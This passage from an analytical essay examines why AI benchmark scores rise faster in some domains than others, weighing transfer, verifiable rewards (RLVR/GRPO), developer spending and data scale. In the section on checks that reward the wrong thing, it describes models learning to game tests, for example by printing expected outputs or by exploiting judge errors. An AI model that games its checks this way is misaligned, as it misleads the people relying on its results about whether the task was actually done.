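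| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. Gemma is the weaker test of transfer because it gained so little in mathematics. But Qwen's results also differ between the two studies. Its IFEval score rose slightly in one and fell by 6.6 points in the other, although both teams started from the same model and took problems from the same collection.

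Some of the apparent transfer may come from how researchers run the tests. Huan and colleagues reported a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench, but Cheng and colleagues measured the untrained model at 54.3%. If the higher starting score is right, about four-fifths of the reported gain did not come from learning to plan.

The result for programming is more consistent. In both studies, Qwen's gain on LiveCodeBench, measured in log-odds, was between 23% and 37% of its gains on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks have different slopes. Still, if the same ratio applied to leading models, a domain that developers trained on directly would progress about three or four times as fast as a neighbouring domain that relied on spillover, which is too large a difference to call secondary.

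However, when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, the model did better on all four of their mathematics benchmarks than it did with mathematics problems alone. On AIME 2024, it scored 46.2% instead of 33.1%. Coding practice seems to have strengthened something the model also uses for mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by the strategies that training favours. They had a language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by approach, such as algebraic simplification or an exhaustive search. With 16 attempts per question, the average number of approaches fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning in its limiting case leaves only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, and keeps their relative frequencies. The chance of choosing a strategy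 that works on a new task is then

chance after training = P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities refer to the model before training. Suppose a model uses three strategies on a planning task, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and mathematics training favours the first two. If only the 20% strategy works on the task, the chance of choosing it doubles to 40%. If only the 50% strategy works, the chance falls to zero, and the model has lost a skill that it had.

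This would make a task's domain less important than the methods it requires. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) found such a pattern within mathematics. Across five models, training examples that shared a target problem's method helped more than examples that shared its topic in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points in one experiment and 14.3 in another. Mathematics training may improve programming because both benefit from careful step-by-step deduction. If so, it would do little to help a model locate a button on a screen.

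These experiments briefly train fairly small, pretrained models on narrow tasks. They provide little evidence about pretraining itself, where the case for a general ability is stronger because a larger model learns from text on every subject at once and its general factor rises with its size. One general ability could therefore explain much of the progress from larger models but less of the progress from reinforcement learning.

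## The view that checkable answers set the pace

On this view, scores rise fastest in checkable domains, where a program can easily decide whether an answer is right, because models can practise there. They practise through reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can compare the answer to a contest problem with the answer key in a fraction of a second, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked, and experts may still disagree.

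### Wei's law and Karpathy's three conditions

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but testing it takes years.

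Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth).
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. The checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
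4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution (low noise).
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei reasons that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates and each carries a lot of information. He thinks this also explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical world.

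Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He wrote that traditional software automates what people can specify exactly, such as bookkeeping, while AI automates what people can verify. For a model to practise a task well, he says, the task must be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Other tasks have to rely on gains that carry over from training on other tasks, or on weaker methods such as imitation. Karpathy therefore expects much faster progress in mathematics and code than in creative work, strategy and tasks that need common sense.

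The lists differ mainly in that Wei's conditions concern checking an answer, while Karpathy's also cover the time and effort needed to make another attempt. It may be obvious whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher properly, but somebody has to unload it before the robot can try again. Long tasks pose a similar problem, since a model could make 60 ten-minute attempts at something else in the time one ten-hour attempt takes.

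Developers can also prepare a check in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a contest problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for a programming problem. Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking a contest answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. RLVR needs the key only during training, and developers hope the trained model will then solve new problems that have no key. Other problems never need a key. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for ever better solutions to a single problem, has worked on finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, where a program can measure every proposal directly.

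### How a model learns from a check

Karpathy called RLVR the major new training stage of 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Its most common form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain with groups of eight attempts:

1. The model attempts the same problem eight times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
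2. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ.
4. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of attempts with positive values becomes more likely and the text of attempts with negative values becomes less likely.

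If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets a normalised reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training applies that reward to every word of the attempt, so a failed solution with nine good steps and one bad one becomes less likely as a whole. Training can distinguish good steps from bad ones only over many attempts.

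| Passes out of 8 | Reward for a pass | Reward for a failure | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column is the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick prove that it scales the size of the update, so a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

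Groups in which every attempt has the same result are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% when p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of these wasted groups at 44%.

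*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers trained a small model on 190 problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the rest of each update mostly kept the model close to its original version.

This rule applies to standard RLVR, but not to every form of reinforcement learning. For example, *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that replace unanimous groups with new samples, and another that uses the model's uncertainty about each word as a substitute signal.

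### Why a check is not enough

For reinforcement learning to raise scores in a domain, the model needs some initial success as well as answers that can be checked. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed this with a puzzle that a program can check perfectly. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The small model they tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never found the path, and its success rate stayed at zero when they trained it with each of four reinforcement learning methods, three of them designed to help when rewards are rare. On an easier version, with three branches of three points, the model started at about 20% and all four methods worked.

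Adding easier puzzles solved the problem with no change to the training method. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve about 85% of the ten-by-ten puzzles. A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles solved about 65% of them. But the easier puzzles had to exercise the right skill. When they had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten.

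Developers run into the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that stayed at zero reward because the task was too hard for the model at the start. The model began to improve once the developers switched to an easier task and then increased the difficulty. However, a very low initial success rate can be enough for a model to learn. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to earn rewards for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, although its average reward before training was 0.022.

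Progress can look sudden because reinforcement learning needs some initial successes. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures. At 5%, the share is 34%. Better pretraining that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 5% would barely change a benchmark score, but it would make reinforcement learning in that domain far more productive. General ability therefore matters on the checkability view too, because a generally stronger model gets its first successes in more domains, and progress then speeds up in those where answers can be checked.

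### Did progress speed up when RLVR arrived?

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, appeared in 2024. If RLVR drives progress in checkable domains, scores there should have risen faster from then on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a faster rise in four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from version 2 of WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and compared how well the curves predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months.

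Progress sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why WeirdML is the exception. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of pace.

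The first explanation is a problem for the simplest form of the checkability view. WeirdML's answers are checkable, since a program can measure how accurate the submitted code is. If progress on WeirdML failed to speed up because developers did not train for its conditions, then checkable answers alone were not enough to speed it up.

The other three measures provide only indirect support. Epoch AI cautions that they lean heavily on programming and mathematics, and that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The study therefore compares checkable tasks before and after reasoning models, but testing the view also requires a comparison with tasks that are hard to check. It also cannot isolate the effect of RLVR, because developers began to use much more computing power per answer at about the same time.

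Coding allows a comparison within a single domain. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says that AI-written code now usually works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he asked models to make a small program as simple as possible, they could not. He suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. This is one programmer's impression, but it is what we would expect if checkable answers set the pace, because it is much easier to test whether code works than whether it is well designed.

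### Checkable tasks that lag

Models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" until developers fixed the problem, even though a one-line program can check the answer. Many visual tasks are also easy to check, but progress on them has been slow. Karpathy himself now says the pattern depends on what AI companies care about as well as what they can verify. He says they have left many checkable tasks out of training because those tasks are worth less money.

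A defender of verifier's law can answer that it describes how easily AI could learn a task, not whether anyone will train AI to do it. That answer is consistent with Wei's wording, but it makes the law much less useful for explaining benchmark scores, because something else would have to explain why scores rise quickly in some of the domains where they could and not in others.

Wei's own evidence has a related weakness, which is that it includes few uncheckable benchmarks to compare with the checkable ones. He notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This record fits the law, but it would also fit a world where AI was improving equally fast at everything.

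### When the check rewards the wrong thing

Models can learn to pass a check without learning the task. Suppose a coding problem has three tests. Seven attempts are genuine solutions with a small bug, and the eighth just prints the three expected outputs. Only the eighth passes, so it gets +2.65 while each of the others gets −0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to print expected outputs and less likely to write a real solution.

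The problem can arise even when the check is accurate. According to a theoretical result in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a model that starts out weak may learn to favour poor reasoning that sometimes happens to reach the right answer. An answer key cannot detect this because it covers only the final answer.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* rewarded its model in stages, and the researchers checked the outputs for tricks that exploited those stages. The paper does not treat the rising reward as proof that the model had become better at writing verified programs.

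Wei's low-noise condition already covers this objection, since a check that accepts tricks doesn't closely track quality. But the objection still makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because if a benchmark uses the same kind of check as the training did, its scores can rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Checks can be noisy even in a mature domain like coding, where some tests reject correct programs.

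### Can developers make any task checkable?

Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects written documents to come with machine-verified checklists that cover, for example, whether the factual claims are accurate and the argument is consistent. He points out that mathematicians and programmers already work this way, with proof checkers and tests.

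Nobody has yet shown that a general substitute for checkable answers works. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, rumours spread in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend reinforcement learning to every domain, but nothing concrete had followed. A language model used as a judge also makes errors, and the model being trained will learn to exploit them, just as it would exploit a weak set of tests.

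Some tasks may look uncheckable only because models are still bad at them. A researcher at MATS, an AI safety research programme, tested this in 2026 by giving one task to 12 models released over several years, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. The task was to reproduce a published experiment in which two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that sees only six in total. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct program and graded three attempts by each model against them.

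Nearly every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, while all three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded. A pass-or-fail score would suggest that the ability appeared suddenly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The researcher concludes that the obstacle was the quality of the early attempts rather than the task, because they were so far from correct that any check would have shown little difference between them.

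In RLVR, a finer check can let a model learn from attempts that all fail. Suppose eight attempts meet 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 7 of the 14 requirements. A pass-or-fail check gives all of them zero, so the model learns nothing. If the reward is the number of requirements met, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the best attempt gets +2.12 and the worst gets −1.41. GRPO can use such graded rewards, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. But even the list of 14 would have been of little use with attempts as poor as GPT-3's.

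This is a good reply to anyone who calls a task uncheckable because current models fail at it, but a weaker argument that all tasks will become checkable. The experiment covers only one task, which is mostly programming, and the researcher could list the requirements because a published paper had already described the correct result. No such list exists for a new research idea whose value will become clear only years later.

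### What the view predicts in each domain

The predictions below apply Wei's and Karpathy's conditions, together with the need for some initial success.

| Domain | How well a model can practise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Tests run in seconds | Fast on whether programs work, slower on whether they are well designed |
| Mathematics | Contest problems have answer keys, but written proofs need a proof checker or a judge | Fast where there is one final answer, slower on proofs until good checks exist |
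| Factual recall | Answers are easy to check, but a model cannot succeed by practice if it never learned the fact | Little gain from RLVR |
| Visual perception | A program that draws a picture knows what is in it | Fast |
| Physical reasoning and robotics | Simulations are cheap to repeat, but real scenes need resetting | Faster in simulation than with real robots |
| Computer use | A script can inspect the result, but live websites change and long attempts are costly | Fast on short tasks in resettable copies of software, slower on live sites and long tasks |
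| Cybersecurity | An attack on a test system either works or fails | Fast |
| Life sciences | Exam questions have keys, but experiments can take days or longer | Fast on exam questions, slow on laboratory results |
| Writing, advice and open-ended work | People must judge quality and often disagree | Slow, except where a substitute such as a scoring rubric works well |

Coding and mathematics are weak tests of the view because developers have also invested heavily in both, so either investment or checkable answers could explain fast progress there. Visual perception is a stronger test. A program can generate endless pictures with known answers, so slow progress would mean that easy checks are not sufficient. If writing scores rose as fast as coding scores without any good substitute for a check, checkable answers would not be necessary for rapid progress either.

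## The view that money and attention set the pace

On this view, scores rise fastest in the domains where developers choose to spend money, staff time and computing power. Improving a domain takes fewer resources when answers are easy to check, but developers still have to decide to work on it. That decision is influenced by which skills customers pay more for, what training tasks and expert knowledge suppliers sell, and which skills well-known benchmarks test.

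### Commercial demand

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that made money from one domain. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's early focus on training models for coding brought in a steady stream of business customers. Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

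Those totals cover every use of Claude. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* lists research, analysis and other complex work alongside coding as customers' uses of it. Revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives a rough minimum for coding revenue. Anthropic said the tool's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion about six months after its release in May 2025, according to a Russian news report, vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. That is about $83 million a month, compared with average total revenue of about $570 million a month over the second half of 2025. Claude Code therefore brought in up to about 15% of the total, and coding as a whole probably brought in more, because customers can also use Claude for programming without Claude Code.

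The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) puts Anthropic's share of business AI use at 32% overall and 42% in coding, without naming who measured it. It describes OpenAI as more focused on consumers, who were sending it over 2.5 billion prompts a day. If demand sets priorities, we would expect the two companies to have worked on different skills.

AI developers also have a reason to favour coding besides customer demand. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's share-sale prospectus, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. A developer with that plan would want excellent programming models even if nobody else paid for them.

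### Buying tasks and expertise

Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments for their models to practise in. An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files, software or simulated websites those actions affect. Each task combines an instruction with a grader, usually a program or a language model that follows a scoring rubric.

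Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. In one of their examples, a model searches a copy of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. In another, it builds a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A single Excel copy might support hundreds of tasks. Because coding environments are cheap to set up, they often contain only one task, such as fixing a bug in a particular version of a program.

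Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights make a purchase four to five times as expensive.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

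Computing power costs far more than environments do. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A developer's task purchases show which domains it favours, but they are a small part of what it spends on those domains.

Training a model on a task can also cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that expensive tasks are worth buying. The estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. With 16 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the same five runs would cost $120. Either way, the same budget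 pays for more training in domains where attempts are short.

Kourabi and Patel, who write for the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, describe who buys what, partly from their own estimates:

- Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Coding is still central, but computer use is a high priority and biology is growing.
- OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. It has bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users.
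- Google DeepMind leaves purchases to individual research teams, which have concentrated on coding and computer use, especially tasks related to machine learning.

Even 500 website copies at $20,000 each would cost OpenAI only $10 million. A lack of money is therefore probably not what delayed progress on simple websites, although good tasks and graders for them would cost extra.

Developers also pay for expert knowledge. Companies such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake recruit doctors, lawyers and financial professionals to design tasks, write model answers and specify how to grade answers. Kourabi and Patel believe Surge's annual revenue is close to $1 billion. Scale AI, previously one of the largest suppliers, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of the company and several of Meta's rivals stopped buying from it.

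Mathematics and coding were the first domains to receive this investment. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the most growth in coding and in office software tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One thought mathematics might be shrinking, and another said mathematics tasks were easy to make but the skills transferred less well to other work. Kourabi and Patel report growing purchases in photography, music and design, though coding remained in greatest demand.

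Developers can also produce many coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. A change qualified only if at least one test failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. Just under 5% qualified, which left 21,336 tasks with working graders. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost between $4 million and $43 million. In medicine and law, developers have to pay professionals for much of this work, so the same budget probably buys less practice there.

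### The pull of prominent benchmarks

Developers compete for the best scores on the benchmarks they report when they release a model. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official publications up to August 2025. Counting them by the year given for each shows how the mix changed.

| What the benchmark tests | Dated 2023 or earlier | Dated 2024 or 2025 |
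|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 6 |
| Tool use | 0 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 5 |
| Pictures and video | 6 | 7 |
| General knowledge | 3 | 4 |
| Reading comprehension and common sense | 3 | 1 |
| Other, such as instruction following and long documents | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 34 |

The share for coding and tool use rose from 6% to 26%. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial applications may be part of the reason, but they did not test this. The shares for factual accuracy and long documents also rose. The table dates the change only roughly because its years are those of the benchmarks, not of the reports that used them.

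Pictures and video are the largest group in the table, with 13 benchmarks. Yet progress on many visual tasks has been slow, which counts against the idea that attention to benchmarks is enough for fast progress. But developers can report a score without training hard for it, and five of the 13 benchmarks cover charts, diagrams, documents or writing in pictures, which are only part of visual perception.

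Benchmarks can also shape training directly. Barber and Denain report that Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. They also say that early coding environments resembled SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. A model trained on tasks this similar to a benchmark may improve more on the benchmark than in ordinary programming.

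Attention can also make a domain's scores look worse. In Deveci and Ataman's data, at least one of the three developers had reached 80% on 27 of the 52 benchmarks, but on few of the coding ones. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. Coding probably looked far from mastery partly because researchers kept replacing its tests with harder ones. Developers had mostly stopped adopting new reading comprehension tests, so that domain looked nearly solved.

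### Karpathy's four factors and the chess story

Karpathy's 2025 explanation of uneven progress depended on whether tasks could be checked. In a post on X after a talk in April 2026, Karpathy (2026) added economics, arguing that revenue and market size dictate what developers include in reinforcement learning. He was still not fully satisfied with the explanation. A written summary of the talk contains what it calls a rough formula:

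capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

An AI model wrote the summary, and Karpathy published it after reading it over. In the talk, he mentioned only some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care".

The formula is better read as a list of factors that help progress than as a calculation. Multiplying the factors implies that a domain with no economic value cannot make unusual progress, however much data and attention it receives. It also counts the same influence more than once, because economic value is a major reason developers give a domain attention and collect data for it.

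Karpathy's own example, chess, shows why economic value should not be a separate requirement. In the transcript in *Andrej Karpathy* (hoctroviet, 2026), he recalls that OpenAI's models improved greatly at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that many people took this for a general advance. He thinks the models improved because somebody at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to pretraining. His only source was something he had seen on the internet, and the AI-written summary presents the extra data only as a possible reason.

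If the story is true, a skill with little commercial value improved because a developer chose to add recorded games to the pretraining data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the moves in those games, so nobody needs to check moves it generates itself. Anyone who compared only the two models' chess results could have mistaken the effect of that choice for a rise in general ability.

### Does money lead progress or follow it?

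Training aimed at a domain can raise scores in it, as Huan and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems showed. It is harder to show that differences in spending explain why leading models have improved faster in some domains than in others, because spending may rise in response to progress rather than cause it.

Anthropic's history is consistent with money driving progress and with progress bringing in money. The Tech Portal attributes the company's success with business customers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first released in June 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. About 98% of the revenue Anthropic earned between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026 came after the end of 2024, so its early progress in coding came before nearly all of the money that customers paid for it.

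Expected revenue could still have motivated that progress. Investors allow a developer to spend on a skill before customers pay for it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure, well above its revenue of $4.59 billion. But outsiders cannot observe what a company expected to earn. A company may also expect to earn more from coding because its models are already getting better at it.

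Most plausibly, a focus on coding produced better models, the models won customers, and those customers made further training on coding worthwhile. This loop could turn a small early lead into a large one, whatever caused the lead. The lead might have come from coding's checkable answers, since one founder told Barber and Denain that developers favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Coding is both, so its rapid progress is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

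Mathematics is a better test because it is often checkable but brings in little revenue. Rapid progress in mathematics would be evidence that checkability sets the pace, unless the prestige of famous problems attracted as much effort as customers would have. Office work is lucrative but often hard to check. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus in effect puts its potential market at $40 trillion, an estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. If scores on office work rose quickly before developers had good ways to grade it, that would be evidence that money sets the pace.

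Developers can also pay for ways to check answers in domains that lack them. Suppose scores on legal work barely moved until a developer hired lawyers to write grading rubrics, and then rose quickly. Money and checkable answers would each explain part of the rise, because spending determined which domain got rubrics and progress depended on having them.

A more direct way to isolate the effect of spending would be to compare developers with different priorities. Suppose developer A starts buying computer-use environments and developer B does not. Over the next year, A's scores rise by 2.0 in log-odds on a computer-use benchmark and by 1.0 on a science benchmark, while B's rise by 1.2 and 0.9. A gained 1.0 more on computer use than on science, and B gained 0.3 more. The difference of 0.7 estimates what the purchases added, provided that A's gap between the two gains would have matched B's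 without them.

This view is hard to verify while developers keep their purchases secret, and they may buy most where they already expect rapid gains. The best evidence of this kind so far is "Claudiness", the tendency of Anthropic's models to do better at multi-step computer tasks than at advanced mathematics. Burnham, who identified the pattern for Epoch AI, considers developers' heavy investment in specialised training data stronger evidence that each skill needs its own work, but he adds that they might invest this way even if training in one domain carried over very well to others. If it does not carry over, he expects broad progress to continue only while growth and investment let developers pay for improvements on every benchmark.

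## The view that data and model size set the pace, and the record of factual recall

On this view, scores in a domain rise as developers gather more data for it and build models large enough to store what the data contain. Robotics scores would then rise slowly mainly because there is far less recorded physical action than text. The best evidence for this view comes from factual recall, where a model has to answer from memory.

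A model learns facts during pretraining, from text that states them, and stores them in its parameters. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach them. If a model never saw the year in which an obscure treaty took effect and can only narrow it down to 500 candidates, a guess is right 0.2% of the time, so only 1.6% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. Even a correct guess teaches the model just one date, whereas practice on a mathematics problem can improve a method that also works on the next problem.

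### How much a model can store

Nobody knows how many facts a real collection of training text contains, or how often each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got round this by inventing people. They gave each person a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the details were random, a model could not work out one from another and had to store them all. The number of possible combinations is

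2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

which is about 2 to the power of 47.6, so each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information.

The researchers turned these details into short biographies with varied wording and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on nothing else. They used the probabilities that each model gave to the correct names and details to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3.

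In a dataset of 10 million invented people, choosing each name from 160 million possible ones adds about 4 bits per person, for a total of 51.6 bits each. Storing the facts about all of them therefore takes 516 million bits, or a model with about 258 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. If each fact appears only 100 times, capacity falls to about 1 bit per parameter, and the model needs to be twice as large.

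By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Models hundreds of times larger still miss many facts, probably because real training text, unlike the biographies, repeats rare facts far fewer than 1,000 times and mixes them with useless text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of every biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. Developers can therefore improve recall with better data as well as with larger models.

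### Size and recall in real models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether size matters as much outside the laboratory. He wrote or collected 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure, and put them to 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Scores rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

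Li's choice of questions probably exaggerates this relationship. He sorted them by which of six reference models, from small to very large, could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Other question sets show the same pattern, but less tightly. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), size accounted for 79% of the variation across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's Llama models recalled more than their size predicted and Google's Gemma models less, so data or training methods also made a difference.

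Li then asked whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. He estimated the monthly change in score at a fixed model size, using developers' own published scores for the four standard benchmarks.

| Questions | Models | Variation explained by size | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's facts | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
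| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |

On the two tests of pure recall, the change is indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that scores on his own test would have risen by 1.29 points a month if models had learned to store facts more compactly as quickly as they have learned to fit other abilities into fewer parameters. The SimpleQA result is based on only ten models, but it matters because Li did not choose those questions.

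Small models have caught up on broader tests. Willison (2026) noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, was one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on Artificial Analysis's general index. Li's slope implies that the two larger models would score 23 and 29 points higher than Qwen 3.8 on his factual questions.

How often a fact appears in text matters too. Li compared how well models recalled facts about bridges, universities and other entities with the number of Wikipedia editions that cover them. For the most widely covered entities, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding or opening years. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them give the year it opened.

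### Recall from MMLU to AA-Omniscience

MMLU was for years the standard test of a model's knowledge, and by January 2025 leading models scored above 90% on it, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). But it never tested recall alone, because a model can use reasoning to eliminate wrong answers from the four options. This helps explain why MMLU scores rose among models of the same size.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of short factual questions without answer choices. Its results show how little reasoning training can do for a model that lacks the facts. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest chat model at the time and was not a reasoning model. At its release, OpenAI reported a SimpleQA score of 62.5% for GPT-4.5 and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released the month before. o3-mini did better on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI measured between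 74% and 77% for it, depending on the setting, and 69% for GPT-4.5.

Two other OpenAI models, released two days apart in April 2025, show a similar result without such an obvious difference in recall. The reasoning model o3 scored 82% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4.1, which does not use extended reasoning, scored 67%. On Li's factual questions, they scored almost the same, at 76.9% and 77.2% respectively.

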